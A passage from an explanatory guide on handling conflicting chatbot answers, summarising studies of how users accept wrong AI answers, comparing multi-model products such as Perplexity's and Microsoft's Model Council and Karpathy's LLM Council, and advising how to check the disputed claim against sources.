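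Participants were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but they still accepted 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often one would lead people to reject a right answer.

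The researchers also varied whether Theta's reply included an explanation or links to sources:

| Participants who gave the same answer as Theta | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Theta was right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| When Theta was wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

The first column looks odd because the researchers chose questions on which the wrong answer seems more plausible. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, so a fuller explanation isn't a good reason to favour one of two conflicting answers. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and gave links, participants who opened at least one link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24%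 for those who opened none. This difference may partly reflect more careful people being more likely to open links.

In the smaller study that included the Tesla question, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer three questions each, then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts. Asking ChatGPT to explain its reasoning or telling it that it was wrong made little difference, and people gave the same answer both times in 44 of 47 cases. Across both rounds, people answered correctly 11 times even though ChatGPT had given them a wrong answer, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

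*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments on second opinions, whose main drawback was that they led people to reject right answers. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with recommendations from an AI model that was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, which had 428 participants, some also saw another person's judgement of each review. They were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but also when it was right, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. By a standard measure, the effect on wrong recommendations was about twice as large as the effect on right ones, but there were three times as many right recommendations.

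Some of the second opinions were poor. One group saw opinions that matched the AI's recommendation on only 30% of the 20 reviews, so the opinions disagreed with the AI on about 14. The AI was wrong on only five reviews, so at least nine of those disagreements were false alarms. A second leading chatbot would raise fewer false alarms, but the experiment shows what can happen when people treat every disagreement as a reason to doubt the first answer.

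In the second experiment, with 516 participants, Lu and colleagues told some people that the second opinions came from another AI model, though they were the same human opinions as before. The label made no significant difference to how people used them. Two of the four groups that saw second opinions were significantly less accurate than people who saw none.

The third experiment let 336 participants decide when to see a second opinion. Having the option produced much the same trade-off overall. But when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI, people who requested at least one followed wrong recommendations less often without rejecting more correct ones. This suggests that a second opinion may be more useful when someone already has doubts than when it appears automatically. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between randomly assigned groups, because these people chose to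 ask.

### Products that ask several models at once

Some products now send a question to several models and compare or merge the answers. Perplexity's Model Council, introduced in early 2026, uses three. According to *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*, these were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 at launch, and another model combined their answers into one that showed where they agreed and differed. The trade publication CIOL describes the feature as a way to spare users from switching between models and comparing answers themselves.

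Microsoft offers two such features in Researcher, a tool in its Copilot product that writes long reports from web pages and a user's work files. In Critique, a GPT model drafts the report and Claude reviews it before the user sees it. In Model Council, each model writes a complete report, and a judge model adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each contributes. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* lists both features as part of its early-access programme.

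Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a free program called LLM Council in November 2025. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) quotes his description of how several models answer a question, then review and rank each other's answers, before a "Chairman" model writes the final response. According to its documentation, *LLM Council*, the program removes the models' names before the ranking so that no model can favour particular models. A model might still prefer an answer that resembles its own. VentureBeat reports that Karpathy wrote the program over a weekend for fun and does not intend to support it.

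| Product | What the user gets | What happens to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Model Council | One combined answer | The combining model describes it |
| Microsoft's Critique | One reviewed report | The reviewing model settles it before the user sees the report |
| Microsoft's Model Council | Two full reports and a summary | The judge model describes it, and the user can compare the reports |
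| LLM Council | One final answer, with each model's answer in its own tab | The chairman settles it, but the user can open the tabs |

A merged answer can hide which model gave which answer, how many supported it and why one disagreed. Suppose two models answer that a few days of the painkiller are safe, and a third warns that it may weaken the man's tablets. A merged answer might read "Short-term use is generally acceptable, but some caution is advisable." This is consistent with all three answers, but it doesn't tell him that whether the painkiller weakens his tablets is unresolved.

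Hiding disagreements can also reduce accuracy. In the worked example, at least one of the two chatbots is right on 896 of 1,000 questions. A merging model that only chose between their answers would therefore get at most 896 right, and it would get 800 right if it chose at random. A user who saw both answers and reliably looked up the 234 disagreements would get 938 right. A merging model that did its own research could get more than 896 right, but the user would then be relying on another answer he can't judge.

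No published study seems to have tested whether any of these products helps users make better decisions. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes Microsoft's test of the quality of Critique's reports. On 100 research tasks, Critique scored 7 points higher overall than the best competing system in the original benchmark paper. It scored 2.6 points higher for factual accuracy than Researcher using a single model, and gained more for depth and presentation. GPT-5.2 graded the reports, so a bias towards GPT's own style could have affected the comparison with other companies' products. The post reports no comparable test of Model Council.

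Someone using one of these products should open the separate answers, if it shows them, and compare them on the detail that matters. Agreement reported in a summary deserves no more trust than agreement the user finds by asking each chatbot separately.

### Settling the disputed claim

Once the follow-up questions have shown that a conflict is real, the user should find the smallest claim on which the answers differ. The man's two chatbots may agree that the painkiller relieves back pain, that he should keep to the dose on the packet and that he shouldn't take it for months. They may differ only on whether it makes his blood pressure tablets less effective. That question is much easier to ask someone else than "Which of these two answers is right?"

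Some conflicts aren't worth settling. If one chatbot dates a bridge to 1911 and another to 1912, a visitor who only wants to know whether it is about a century old doesn't need to find out which is right, but a local historian writing the bridge's plaque does.

Asking a third chatbot is a poor way to break a tie. A two-to-one majority among three leading chatbots is right only 62% of the time on yes-or-no questions, according to the earlier estimate.

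Where to look depends on the claim. For a drug interaction, the user can read the leaflet that comes with the tablets or ask a pharmacist, who can take the patient's other conditions into account. For a passport fee, the user should check the government's own page, and for a quotation, the document it supposedly comes from. If two chatbots reach different totals from the same figures, a calculator or spreadsheet will usually settle it. But opening a source isn't enough on its own. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' small study, people checked sources in 30 cases and still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer in four of them. The user has to find the sentence or number that decides the disputed point and make sure it applies to their case.

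If the man has to act before he can find out which answer is right, he should consider what would happen if each were wrong. Waiting unnecessarily would leave him with a sore back for another day, whereas taking the painkiller could raise his blood pressure if the warning was right. He can keep taking his blood pressure tablets, hold off on the painkiller, and ask the pharmacist in the morning whether the two are safe together.
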